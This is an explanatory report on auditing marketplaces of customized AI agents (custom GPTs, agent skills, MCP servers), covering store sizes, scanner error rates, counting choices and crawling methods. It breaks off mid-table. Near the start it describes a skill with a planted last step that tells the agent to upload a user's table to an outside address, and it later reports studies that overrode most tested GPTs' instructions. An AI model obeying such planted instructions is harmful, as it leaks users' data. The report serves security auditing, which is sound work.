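# Auditing marketplaces of customized AI agents

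## What is sold and shared in AI agent marketplaces

A customized AI agent is an AI model to which a third party has given instructions, files or tools for a particular purpose. The third party may be a company, a teacher or a hobbyist, and usually did not help build the model. People publish these agents, and the parts for making them, in online marketplaces, which include stores, hubs, registries and directories. Some are run by the companies that make the models and others by outsiders. Each entry, or listing, has a name, a description, a publisher and any other data the marketplace's operator makes public. Researchers, security firms and governments audit the marketplaces to learn how many listings steal data, break marketplace rules or otherwise put users at risk.

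Most of these audits cover custom GPTs, skills or MCP servers, which differ considerably in what they contain and where they run.

### Custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and can share with others. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its parts as instructions on behaviour, tone and limits; sample prompts to start a conversation; "knowledge", meaning uploaded files that the GPT can consult; and built-in tools such as web search or image generation. A GPT can also reach outside services through apps, which each user connects, or through actions, which call an external API that the builder chooses. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or a service from another. A GPT can have apps or actions, but not both.

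*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, by Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, gives the example of a calendar assistant. The builder writes instructions for booking meetings and defines an action with parameters for location, preferred times and email address. ChatGPT's model receives both. When a user types that she needs a dentist on Thursday, the model determines whether the action applies, extracts the values from her message and sends them to the scheduling service. The builder cannot read her conversation, but the outside service receives whatever the action sends, and OpenAI does not audit how the service handles it. A builder could also collect her precise location even though the scheduling service's privacy policy rules that out.

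Most GPTs have no actions, which let a GPT send data to an outside API. Of the 343,122 GPTs that Carrillo and colleagues collected, 8,192 (about 2.4%) had at least one.

### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and instructions for one task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a skill that summarizes CSV files, the plain-text tables that spreadsheet programs export. When someone asks an agent for a summary of last month's sales, the agent loads the instructions from SKILL.md into its context (the text the model works from), opens the table, runs a bundled script if the instructions call for one, and writes the summary.

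The agent does all of this with its own privileges, so a skill's instructions can use whatever ability it has to read the user's files, reach the internet and run commands. In Yang and colleagues' version, someone has planted a last step telling the agent to upload the table to an outside address for "validation". That attack needs no code, so a check of the scripts alone would miss it.

### MCP servers

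An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, give the example of a server with a tool for the current weather. The AI application, which the protocol calls the host, opens a separate connection to each server, requests a list of its tools, and adds them to those the model can choose from. If the user asks whether to take an umbrella, the model selects the weather tool and the host sends the call with the name of the city. The server returns the data, and the model uses it to answer the user.

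A server can supply data and prompt templates as well as tools. Its tools may change after someone connects it, and it can notify the host when they do.

### Who publishes, who hosts, who supplies the model

The user who builds a custom GPT publishes it, and OpenAI does nearly everything else. It hosts the GPT, supplies the model, and moves the GPT to a similar current model when the old one is no longer available. A GPT's behaviour can therefore change even when its builder hasn't edited it. Many GPTs never reach the public store, because builders can keep them private or share them by link or within a company. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, a company can let its staff use any GPT built outside the company, only approved ones, or none.

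A skill runs wherever the user's agent runs, on whatever model that agent uses. Its author either uploads the package to a hub or links to a code repository, and the user installs a copy. Some marketplaces for MCP servers fetch the code to run on the user's own machine, others run the server in the cloud, and others only keep an index.

The developer of a ChatGPT app hosts it as an MCP server, while OpenAI reviews the submission, lists the app and supplies the model (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026, *Confused ChatGPT*). Users can connect several apps and use them in one chat, for example to book a flight to Tokyo with one app and add the departure to their calendar with another.

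An auditor can download a skill and read every line of it, but a remote server's code stays on someone else's machine, so she can only send it requests and look at the replies.

### The stores and their sizes

| Kind of store | Example | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store for custom GPTs | GPT Store | over 3 million, January 2024 | all GPTs that users had created, listed or not (Carrillo and colleagues) |
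| App directory | ChatGPT apps | 888, May 2026 | apps in the public directory (Wang and colleagues) |
| Skill hub | SkillsMP | over 4 million, 2026 | skill files in its index (Yang and colleagues) |
| Skill hub | ClawHub | 85,130, 2026 | skills that one crawl retrieved (Yang and colleagues) |
| MCP registry | MCP.so | 15,704, 2025 | server entries (Guo and colleagues) |
| MCP registry | MCP Market | 13,830, 2025 | server entries (Guo and colleagues) |

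These numbers measure different things, so they can't be added together. The figure of three million for GPTs is old and includes private ones. Guo and colleagues also counted servers at four smaller MCP marketplaces, from 7,675 at Glama down to 1,560 at Cursor Directory, but 41.9% of the projects they found appeared in more than one marketplace. Only 49.1% of the 17,630 raw entries they gathered across all six marketplaces passed their checks. The rest included placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and repositories with no working code.

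The app directory is tiny by comparison, probably because a developer has to run a server and pass OpenAI's review. But it is growing fast. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps in December 2025, and 369 new ones appeared in March 2026 alone.

Skill hubs are more open. ClawHub, which serves users of the agent OpenClaw, publishes each skill's version history, download count and security scan results. SkillsMP, a far larger index, runs no scanner of its own.

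Other sites host characters that users write for other people to chat with. A character needs little more than a prompt describing who it is and how it talks. Carrillo and colleagues name FlowGPT and Miniapp as platforms where creators work only with prompts, so whatever a user discloses stays within the platform. Poe and ChatGPT also let creators connect outside services.

### The retirements of 2026 and 2027

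OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and is moving their builders to plugins, which bundle reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026), the new design spans both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These plugins are different from the more limited ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI dropped earlier.

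The closure began before the December date. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), creation ended in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October, except in FedRAMP workspaces, which come under the US government's security programme for cloud services. FedRAMP workspaces and Enterprise customers with an approved deferral also have a later retirement date, which has changed. OpenAI's help pages gave it as 11 February 2027 in October, but Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, checked against the vendors' pages on 4 December, gives 28 February 2027. Januschewsky's *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (2026) cites the same later date for approved deferrals from OpenAI's FAQ on 7 December.

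A GPT's retirement timetable depends more on where it was built than on the user's subscription plan. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* puts public GPTs from affected Enterprise workspaces on the Enterprise timetable, even for people who open them from a personal account.

A GPT's instructions, knowledge files and connected apps carry over to the new plugin, but Januschewsky reports that its custom actions, choice of model and sharing settings do not, and that every new plugin starts out private. The public stock of GPTs will therefore not automatically reappear as plugins. Blanco (2026) warns in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that old links will also stop working. Any study tracking GPT Store listings over time will no longer be able to follow them.

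Google is doing something similar with Gems, its customized versions of Gemini. *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026) announced on 30 September that skills would replace them, and *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026) reported a rollout from October to mid-November. According to *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* (Siddiqui, 2026), Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November 2026 and disappear on 17 December. Business and enterprise customers keep them until at least 1 March 2027, so reports that Gems will go "from March 2027" are right only for work accounts. Schools and universities keep them until at least 1 June 2027.

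Google's Gems automatically become draft skills. Google and Microsoft have both built their skills on the SKILL.md format that the open hubs use, and Anthropic's Claude also accepts skill files. Knowing how to read skills is therefore useful to an auditor in more places than knowledge of GPTs ever was.

### What an audit does, and how to read its error rates

An audit of a marketplace has four steps. The auditor first collects the listings, usually with a crawler, a program that visits the store's pages or queries its API and saves the results. She then classifies them by their text, code and metadata, for instance by whether a skill looks malicious or harmless. Because this classification can be wrong, she tests a sample of the listed items by running them or sending them messages. She repeats the process weeks or months later to see what has changed.

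Classification nearly always involves an automated tool, since nobody can read four million files, and every such tool passes some bad listings and flags some good ones. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills, 200 of them malicious, and a scanner (a tool that rates a listing's security risk) sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
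| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of listings that have the property in question (here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of bad listings that the scanner flags (180 out of 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of good listings that it does not flag (9,310 out of 9,800, or 95%). Precision is the share of flagged listings that are bad (180 out of 670, or about 27%), so nearly three in four flags are wrong despite the scanner's high sensitivity and specificity.

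The reason is that harmless skills are so numerous that a small error rate among them swamps the true finds. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the scanner treats malicious and benign skills, whereas precision also depends on the share of skills in the store that are malicious. Yang and colleagues tested six real detectors on skills with known labels. The best of those that hubs use, Cisco's skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones, so its sensitivity was 95.1% and its specificity 82.2%. At those rates, it would flag about 190 malicious skills and 1,744 benign ones in the invented store, a precision just under 10%. In a collection that was 60% malicious, roughly the mix in the researchers' test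 data, the same rates would give a precision of about 89%. A vendor could truthfully quote the 89% figure, but a store's users would learn very little from it.

By the same arithmetic, the share of listings that a scanner flags is a poor estimate of the share that are malicious. In the invented store, the scanner flags 6.7% of skills when 2% are malicious. On ClawHub, Yang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's skillspector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it had analyzed, but that figure should not be read as the proportion of malware.

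In a real audit, the hardest number in the table to fill in is the 20, the count of malicious skills that the scanner missed. The auditor can calculate the precision by checking the 670 flagged skills by hand, which is tedious but possible. To count the missed skills, she has to examine those that the scanner passed, and in the invented store she would read about 467 of them, on average, for each malicious one she found.

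## Deciding what to count

Before collecting any listings, an auditor has to decide what counts as one item (the unit), what makes an item bad (the rule), and how much each item adds to the total (the weight). Two careful audits of the same store can produce rates that differ several-fold just because the auditors made these choices differently.

### Copies, versions and publishers

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills that 50 accounts had published on ClawHub. Yang and colleagues reused this collection in their test of detectors, but first they compared the files inside each skill and threw out the duplicates. That left 193. (They compared skills across six datasets, so some of the 510 that dropped out may have been copies of skills in another dataset.)

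The right count depends on who is using it. A user browsing ClawHub could have installed any of the 703 malicious skills, and each copy under another name made that more likely. A programmer writing detection rules learns nothing new from the copies, so 193 is a better measure of the variety she faces. The store's operator should probably look at publishers first, because two accounts had published 569 of the skills (81%), and suspending them would have removed most of the malware.

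That wouldn't work in the GPT Store. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found 2,051 GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, made by 1,634 builders, or about 1.3 each.

Duplicates are also hard to define. Yang and colleagues removed only exact copies, so a copy with one word changed in one file still counted as a separate skill. Their data included 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and none were removed as duplicates. Yet according to Guo, Jia and colleagues, 86 of them came from a single upload of skills that used nearly identical templates to impersonate brands such as Spotify and DocuSign. Counting that upload as one attack would cut the total from 157 to 72.

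Matching by name has the opposite fault of treating different plugins as one, since two people can both call a plugin "code-review". In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied marketplaces for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose plugins bundle skills, commands and other parts. They found that 38.7% of plugin names occurred more than once. Most of the repeats came from aggregators, which re-register other people's plugins. Three aggregators held 12.1% of the 8,351 plugins studied.

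Software that looks for similar text and code falls between the two methods. Hereiz and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that used this approach on 20,000 skills and concluded that undeclared reuse had inflated the number of skills by a factor of 3.5. In 40% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors, so counting publishers instead of skills wouldn't fully solve the problem.

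Counting old versions also inflates the total. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May 2026, which had 187,423 rows but only 67,478 current skills. The registry's automated review rated 206 of the current skills malicious, or 0.31%. An auditor who divided the same 206 by the number of rows would get only 0.11%. Older versions still matter for some purposes, because someone who installed a skill in March and never updated it is still running the March version.

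An audit of MCP servers can count the servers or the individual tools on them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers. Only 36% of the tools could change anything outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, but 58% of the servers (11,174) had at least one tool that could. The server figure is more useful to a company deciding which servers its staff may connect, because connecting a server normally brings in all of its tools.

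### Violating, vulnerable or malicious

The simplest way to decide which listings are bad is to apply the store's own rules. Shen and colleagues drew eleven forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's terms and policies: illegal activity, child sexual abuse material, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violation and government decisions. They called a GPT "misused" if its name, description or suggested opening prompts showed that it fell under one of these. They found 2,051 misused GPTs, or 0.27% of the 755,297 they had collected.

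They left out legal opinions, financial advice and health consultation, three scenarios that an earlier study had used. OpenAI's guidance on these had become vaguer with each update, and they feared false positives. The decision was reasonable but significant. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* that one third-party directory listed 15,990 GPTs for health and wellness alone. Many of them may be harmless, but a stricter reading of the policy could have produced a much higher violation rate from the same data. OpenAI could also have changed the rate by rewriting its policy.

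The count also depends on where the auditor looks for violations. Under the rule that Shen and colleagues adopted, a GPT with an innocent description doesn't count as misused, however it behaves in conversation. They checked separately for hidden intentions and found 446 GPTs displaying web domains that VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus engines, had marked as malicious. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) instead applies the GPT Store's usage policy to conversations, by sending GPTs prompts designed to draw out forbidden answers. This approach would flag a "homework helper" that explains how to launder money, but not a GPT with a lurid name that refuses every improper request.

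Yang and colleagues needed a rule that didn't depend on any store's policy, because "malicious" had different meanings across their datasets. They sorted skills by intent (whether the skill is designed to compromise its user) and by harm (whether its behaviour can do damage, whatever the intent).

| Intent | Harmful behaviour | No harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
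| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

Only the category in the bottom row depends on whether a skill does harm. A skill written to steal passwords is malicious even if the server it sends them to no longer exists. A well-meant backup skill that sometimes deletes the originals is risky. A skill with scrambled instructions that nobody can explain is suspicious, whatever the instructions actually do.

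Yang and colleagues applied this grid by hand to the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues, confirming 95 as malicious and reclassifying 34 as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious. Liu and colleagues had found their 157 among 98,380 skills, so the relabelling alone lowers the prevalence of malicious skills from 0.16% to about 0.10%. Yang and colleagues also confirmed only 148 of the 193 distinct skills from *MalSkillBench* as malicious, even though two experienced security researchers had already checked the whole original collection, so experts evidently disagree about what counts as malicious.

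The grid's weakness is that reviewers can't observe intent in a file and have to infer it from the code and text. An attacker who deliberately looks sloppy may well end up in the "risky" box.

Still, the distinction between "violating", "vulnerable" and "malicious" is worth making because each term describes a different problem. A violating listing breaks the store's rules, so the operator can remove it. A vulnerable one has a flaw that somebody else could exploit, and its developer may welcome a report. A malicious one comes from a publisher who intends harm. For example, an AI girlfriend on the GPT Store violates OpenAI's policy but may be secure. A tax calculator published in good faith may reveal its private files to anyone who asks.

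The share of GPTs counted as unsafe can vary widely even within one sample, depending on how "unsafe" is defined. Su and colleagues tested 1,000 GPTs, favouring those that could run code or handle files. They overrode the instructions of 946 (94.6%). Checking by hand, they found eight (0.8%) that offered services against OpenAI's policy, including gambling and virtual girlfriends. They also looked for GPTs that send users to malicious websites and found none.

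These categories differ in kind, not just in severity. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious, the latter being 38% of the total. NVIDIA's scanner skillspector, which looks for risks such as excessive permissions, had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the malicious ones. An auditor who looked for malware only among skillspector's warnings would have missed nearly all of it. Koc and colleagues caution that these verdicts are the registry's own automated decisions, which people have not confirmed. "Suspicious" also has a different meaning here than in the grid, where it covers only skills of uncertain intent.

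### Counting each listing once, or by use

An ordinary prevalence figure gives a skill that nobody has ever installed the same influence as one with a million users. To change that, the auditor can give each listing a weight:

weighted share = (sum of the weights of the bad listings) / (sum of the weights of all listings)

If every listing has a weight of one, the weighted share of bad listings is their prevalence. If the weights are download counts, it is the chance that a randomly chosen download is of a bad listing.

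In the invented store, 200 of the 10,000 skills are malicious. If each malicious skill has 10 downloads and each harmless one has 1,000, only about 0.02% of downloads are malicious, although 2% of the skills are. If a single malicious skill reaches a million downloads, the share weighted by downloads rises to 9.3% while the prevalence stays at 2%. The unweighted figure describes what publishers supply, and the weighted one comes closer to what users are exposed to.

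Stein's study shows how far apart the two can be on real data. It covers tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, on servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools using a taxonomy from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools plan or analyse, and action tools change something outside the agent. A separate label records whether a server is general-purpose, giving access to an open environment such as the whole web or a user's computer, or narrow-purpose, giving access only to something specific such as one company's service. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

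| Kind of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for tickets on Ticketmaster | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | Any of the three above | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | Controlling a computer with mouse clicks | 14.3% | 45.4% |

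Someone who counted tools would conclude that agents mostly look things up, but weighting by downloads suggests that they mostly do things.

Weighting by downloads also shows growth in action tools, which rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. The growth came first from tools for specific software and then increasingly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, but an auditor who only counted servers would have missed this shift because their share of published servers stayed near 21%.

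Stein also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. The study estimated each occupation's stakes from workers' survey answers about how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than the general pattern would predict. The number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The monitoring, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, was meant to provide early signals of this kind.

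The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code history rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. About half of the downloads of action tools came from the United States, but this figure covers only PyPI, whose users are largely Western.

The headline comparison of 36% and 65% needs some care because the first figure covers all the tools, while the second covers only those on the 3,854 of 19,388 servers that Stein could match to download data. About 64% of the matched servers had an action tool, against 58% of all servers, so the difference in coverage may explain a little of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

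A more serious problem is that npm and PyPI record server installations, not tool use. Stein therefore counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 20 tools for editing documents and five for reading them, 1,000 installations add 20,000 uses to the action count and 5,000 to the perception count, even if nobody edits anything. This method also gives extra weight to servers with many tools.

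Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On npm, the top 13 servers (1% of those with data) took 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 13 took 42.9%. A weighted result based on 177,436 tools can therefore depend mostly on a couple of dozen servers. Each of npm's top 13 accounts for about 6% of its downloads on average, so one wrong label among them could move the npm result by several points. Wrong labels are plausible, because human checkers agreed with the model only 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose.

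Stein checked the downloads against counts from Smithery, which tracks how often people use servers through its own software, including remote servers that never generate a download. In the text of the study, IT tools make up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads. In an appendix table, the Smithery figure is 65% or 75%, depending on the unit, and scientific research makes up 23% of use on Smithery but 3% of downloads. Either way, downloads seem to overstate the share of software developers. But the check can't confirm the rise of action tools, because it compared fields of work and Smithery's counts had no monthly breakdown.

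Some studies weight by popularity without describing it that way. Hereiz and colleagues kept only repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), which reduced their sample from 10,646 repositories to 1,926 and in effect gave the rest a weight of zero. That is sensible for a study of how people maintain plugins, and their main findings held with cut-offs of five and 25 stars. The same filter could ruin a search for malware, because a malicious plugin uploaded yesterday probably has no stars.

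### How use counts get inflated

Weighting by use also lets builders influence the result. GPTs with more conversations appeared higher in the GPT Store's search results, so builders had a motive to inflate the count. Su and colleagues describe builders who used automation software to send messages to their own GPTs, and others who formed groups to use one another's GPTs.

Su and colleagues found only two suspected cases among their 1,000 GPTs. The clearer one is Scientific Calculator, which went from zero to 25,000 conversations on 15 March 2024 while gaining fewer than 50 reviews. This was odd, because conversations and the number of ratings usually rise together (the rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 in the store's seven named categories). It isn't proof, since a link from a popular website might also bring many users who never leave a rating.

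Conversation counts are imprecise even when no one has manipulated them. The store displays them as "6K+" or "1M+", which Shen and colleagues had to convert to the minimum values, 6,000 and 1,000,000.

Download counts can overstate the number of users even when no one is cheating. Each time a developer sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine and adds a server to it, the registry may record another download, so one company with an automated set-up can look like thousands of users. A publisher could presumably write a script to inflate the count on purpose.

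Inflated downloads would distort the weights, and could also distort tests of detectors. For their harmless test samples, Guo, Jia and colleagues used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, reasoning that these were popular and had passed the store's screening. If an attacker got a malicious skill past the screening and inflated its downloads, it could end up among the harmless samples, and a detector that caught it would be marked wrong.

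One compromise is to use the counts only to sort listings into broad bands and sample from each band. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) did this with 10,000 GPTs from three bands of conversation count. A builder who doubles a GPT's count then affects the sampling only if the GPT crosses into a higher band. Rounding also matters much less, such as when "6K+" might mean 6,900.

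## Collecting listings from a store without a full index

Many marketplaces let people search for listings but don't publish a complete list, so an auditor usually has to piece one together. Mobile app stores posed the same problem a decade earlier. Viennot, Garcia and Nieh (2014), in *PlayDrone*, built the first crawler that could cope with the size of Google Play, and used it to index more than 1.1 million Android apps every day. Google had put obstacles in the way of indexing, which they got around with what they called "hacking techniques". (Whether the law or a store's terms allow this is a separate matter.)

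Auditors of AI marketplaces still work in much the same way, but they often learn less. PlayDrone was able to release the source code of more than 880,000 free apps because anyone who downloads an Android app can decompile it, or turn the finished program back into readable code. Skills are just as open to inspection, but auditors can't download a program for a custom GPT.

### The four steps of a crawl

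A crawler finds the listings' identifiers, which is usually the hard part, then fetches the metadata for each one, saves a dated copy, and checks later for changes.

Hou and Wang (2024), in *GPTZoo*, give the example of a GPT called Consensus, whose link contains the identifier g-bo0FiWLY7. The same identifier appears in OpenAI's store and in outside directories, which makes duplicates easy to spot. But an auditor can't find GPTs by guessing identifiers. If the nine characters after the hyphen are random letters and digits, there are about 4.5 billion possible identifiers for each of the three million GPTs that users had created by January 2024.

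An auditor who has a GPT's identifier can easily retrieve its manifest, a file that describes what the GPT does and which tools it has. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) did this in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* by sending each identifier to OpenAI's servers. If no public GPT had that identifier, the server returned a 404 error, the web's standard code for "not found".

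The date on the saved copy matters because stores can change quickly. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of visible skills on ClawHub nearly doubled over 91 days in the first half of 2026, so two auditors who crawled it three months apart would have studied very different collections.

### Searching the GPT Store

The GPT Store's homepage shows only about 200 featured or trending GPTs. To find the rest, Shen and colleagues built a crawler, GPTracker, that searches the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saves the metadata of every GPT that comes up. It repeats these searches every two weeks. If a GPT found earlier doesn't come up again, the crawler opens its page directly, because the GPT may still be in the store.

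GPTracker had found 511,479 GPTs after its first round on 26 March 2024 and 755,297 after its sixteenth on 23 October. The second figure is a running total, so it includes GPTs that had since disappeared, as well as old GPTs that GPTracker first found in a later round. The 48% increase therefore does not measure how fast the store grew.

The main advantage of this method is that all the data come straight from the official store and are at most two weeks old, but the crawler can find only the GPTs that OpenAI's search engine returns. An English word list probably also misses some GPTs in other languages, though about 2% of the ordinary GPTs it found were in Korean.

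An earlier crawl searched more widely. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) analysed 334,348 of the 349,000 GPTs in Beetrove, a public dataset built by crawling the web for several days as a search engine does. The store's keyword search displayed only 12 more GPTs at a time, so collecting 349,000 that way would have taken more than 29,000 batches, even with no repeats.

### Borrowing a directory's list

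Outside directories have already collected many of the listings. Su and colleagues listed eight such directories, which ranged in size on 28 March 2024 from about 10,000 GPTs in AwesomeGPTs to 798,000 in GPTs App. GPTs App had 56% more entries than GPTracker had found in the official store two days earlier.

According to Hou and Wang, GPTs App grew large by crawling the official store, accepting submissions from users, finding GPTs through search engines and monitoring social media. They collected 810,344 links from its pages, which show 24 GPTs each. Cleaning the records reduced these to 763,472, and removing repeated identifiers left 730,420. The cleaning is slightly worrying because it removed records with invalid text or outlying values, and a GPT with a garbled description or an implausible conversation count might be what an auditor is looking for.

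Using many directories doesn't guarantee better coverage. Wu and colleagues drew on 13 sources in May 2024 and collected about 119,000 GPTs, a small fraction of the number GPTs App alone listed that month. Two of the sources supplied 95% of the entries, and about a fifth of all entries were duplicates.

Some directories also hold an unusual selection of GPTs. Zhao and colleagues crawled all of EpicGPTstore, where builders submit their own GPTs, and obtained 4,186. Because these builders had made an extra effort to advertise, they may well have been more interested in making money than the average builder. That suited the study, which partly examined how builders earn money outside OpenAI's platform, but it would distort an estimate for the whole store.

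The easiest method is to ask a directory's owner for the complete dataset, but the auditor then depends on the owner's account of how the data was compiled. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, got the GPTsHunter dataset this way. For another directory, GPTStore.AI, they saved every page once a week from December 2023 to May 2024.

Directories can also be out of date. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) therefore introduces a tool that reads GPTs' privacy settings from the official store instead. Its test covered only 500 GPTs, 109 of which relied on outside services.

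For a newer version of their study, Su and colleagues combined directories with search in January 2025. They took links from GPTs App, GPTsHunter and GPTStore.AI and fetched the current metadata from OpenAI. They then searched for the names of these GPTs, collected the related GPTs, and expanded outwards from there in a breadth-first search. This has an advantage over a fixed word list because the search terms come from the builders, in whatever language they write. Using five computers, each running ten processes, they found 722,349 valid GPTs.

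| Crawl | Date | How it found GPTs | GPTs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetrove, used by Zhao and colleagues | Early 2024 | Crawling the web | 349,000 |
| GPTracker, first round (Shen and colleagues) | 26 March 2024 | 10,000 English search words | 511,479 |
| Wu and colleagues | May 2024 | 13 sources, mostly small directories | About 119,000 |
| Hou and Wang | May 2024 | One large directory | 730,420 |
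| GPTracker, all 16 rounds (Shen and colleagues) | To 23 October 2024 | 10,000 English search words | 755,297 |
| Su and colleagues | January 2025 | Three directories, then GPT names as search terms | 722,349 |

The three largest collections are within 5% of one another in size, but this doesn't show that each contains nearly every public GPT, because they are not independent. GPTs App gets some of its entries from the official store, and Su and colleagues got some of theirs from GPTs App, so all three could be missing a GPT that the store's search never returns. Estimating how many GPTs a crawl has missed takes a separate calculation.

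### Registries with an API, and GitHub

Some registries make their whole list available. The crawler for *Red Skills or Blue Skills* (2026) read ClawHub's registry through cursor-based pagination, in which each page of results includes a marker for where the next one starts. It followed the markers to the end, then requested each skill's details and files.

Other stores have an API that only answers searches. The registry SkillsMP is one, so in January 2026 the crawl for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) searched it for names beginning with each letter or group of letters, and found 73,193 skills. The crawl got another 25,187 from skills.rest, a registry it could go through page by page. Liu and colleagues checked all 98,380 for malware. Both registries index public GitHub repositories, so the crawl could not reach skills shared privately or inside a company.

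An auditor can also search GitHub directly for SKILL.md files, but GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable* (2026) split its search into more than 40 narrower queries. Forty queries can return at most 40,000 results, so most of the 138,133 distinct skills in its dataset probably came from its two other methods, copying whole repositories and reading a registry's API.

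*GitSkills* (2026), released the same month, also searched GitHub and removed identical files. It found 1,877,981 distinct skill files, nearly 14 times as many, and describes that count as a lower bound. The crawls may have run at different times, but a gap that large probably has more to do with how thoroughly each one searched. Reporting only that GitHub was searched is therefore not an adequate description of the method.

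Some projects combine many sources. *SkillCorpus* (2026) uses 62. For 38 of them it copies a repository, and for another 19 it reads "awesome lists", which are links recommended by volunteers on GitHub. Only five are indexes, catalogues or site maps of marketplaces and similar sites. Recommended skills are presumably better than average, so a sample that relied heavily on awesome lists would probably make the ecosystem look safer than it is.

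The directory of ChatGPT apps is small enough to avoid most of these difficulties. Wang and colleagues crawled all 888 apps on 4 May 2026, requesting only what any user would receive on connecting to an app. They worked out the directory's past growth from the publication dates recorded in OpenAI's system (32 older apps by OpenAI itself had no date). This method needs only one crawl, but it misses apps that were removed before the crawl, so the real count for an earlier month such as January may have been higher.

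### From candidates to a dataset

The first list from a crawl usually contains a lot of rubbish. Stein began with 73,338 possible MCP servers and kept 19,388, or 26%. The candidates came from GitHub repositories that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the page that introduces a project), from the Smithery registry, and from two well-known lists of servers. Each candidate then had to pass four filters:

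- It was not a duplicate.
- It had at least one star on GitHub.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it to be a real MCP server, and not documentation or unrelated code.
- Its README or description clearly defined its tools.

These filters are sensible for a study of what agents can do, since nobody can classify a tool without a description. For a security audit, a lack of readable documentation is a poor reason to exclude a server, because a malicious publisher has little incentive to document it properly. The star filter also drops the newest uploads, as with plugins.

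All 1,366 servers on the two well-known lists were already in the results from GitHub or Smithery, which is some evidence that the search missed few prominent servers.

Guo and colleagues used stricter rules on the code itself. They excluded repositories with an empty README and only an initial commit (a saved change to the code), unmodified copies of other projects or templates, and projects without a commit in the past 12 months. A reviewer checked repositories with fewer than five source files. This reduced 16,950 server entries to 8,060. When they checked 500 entries by hand, the filter had correctly identified invalid servers 93.5% of the time.

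Yet they also report that 21.9% of the servers that passed had been inactive for over a year, so the crawler can't have applied the 12-month rule strictly. The rule is also questionable for a security audit, because people can still install abandoned servers, whose flaws no one is fixing.

### What the metadata include

| Listing | What the crawler obtained | What it did not |
|---|---|---|
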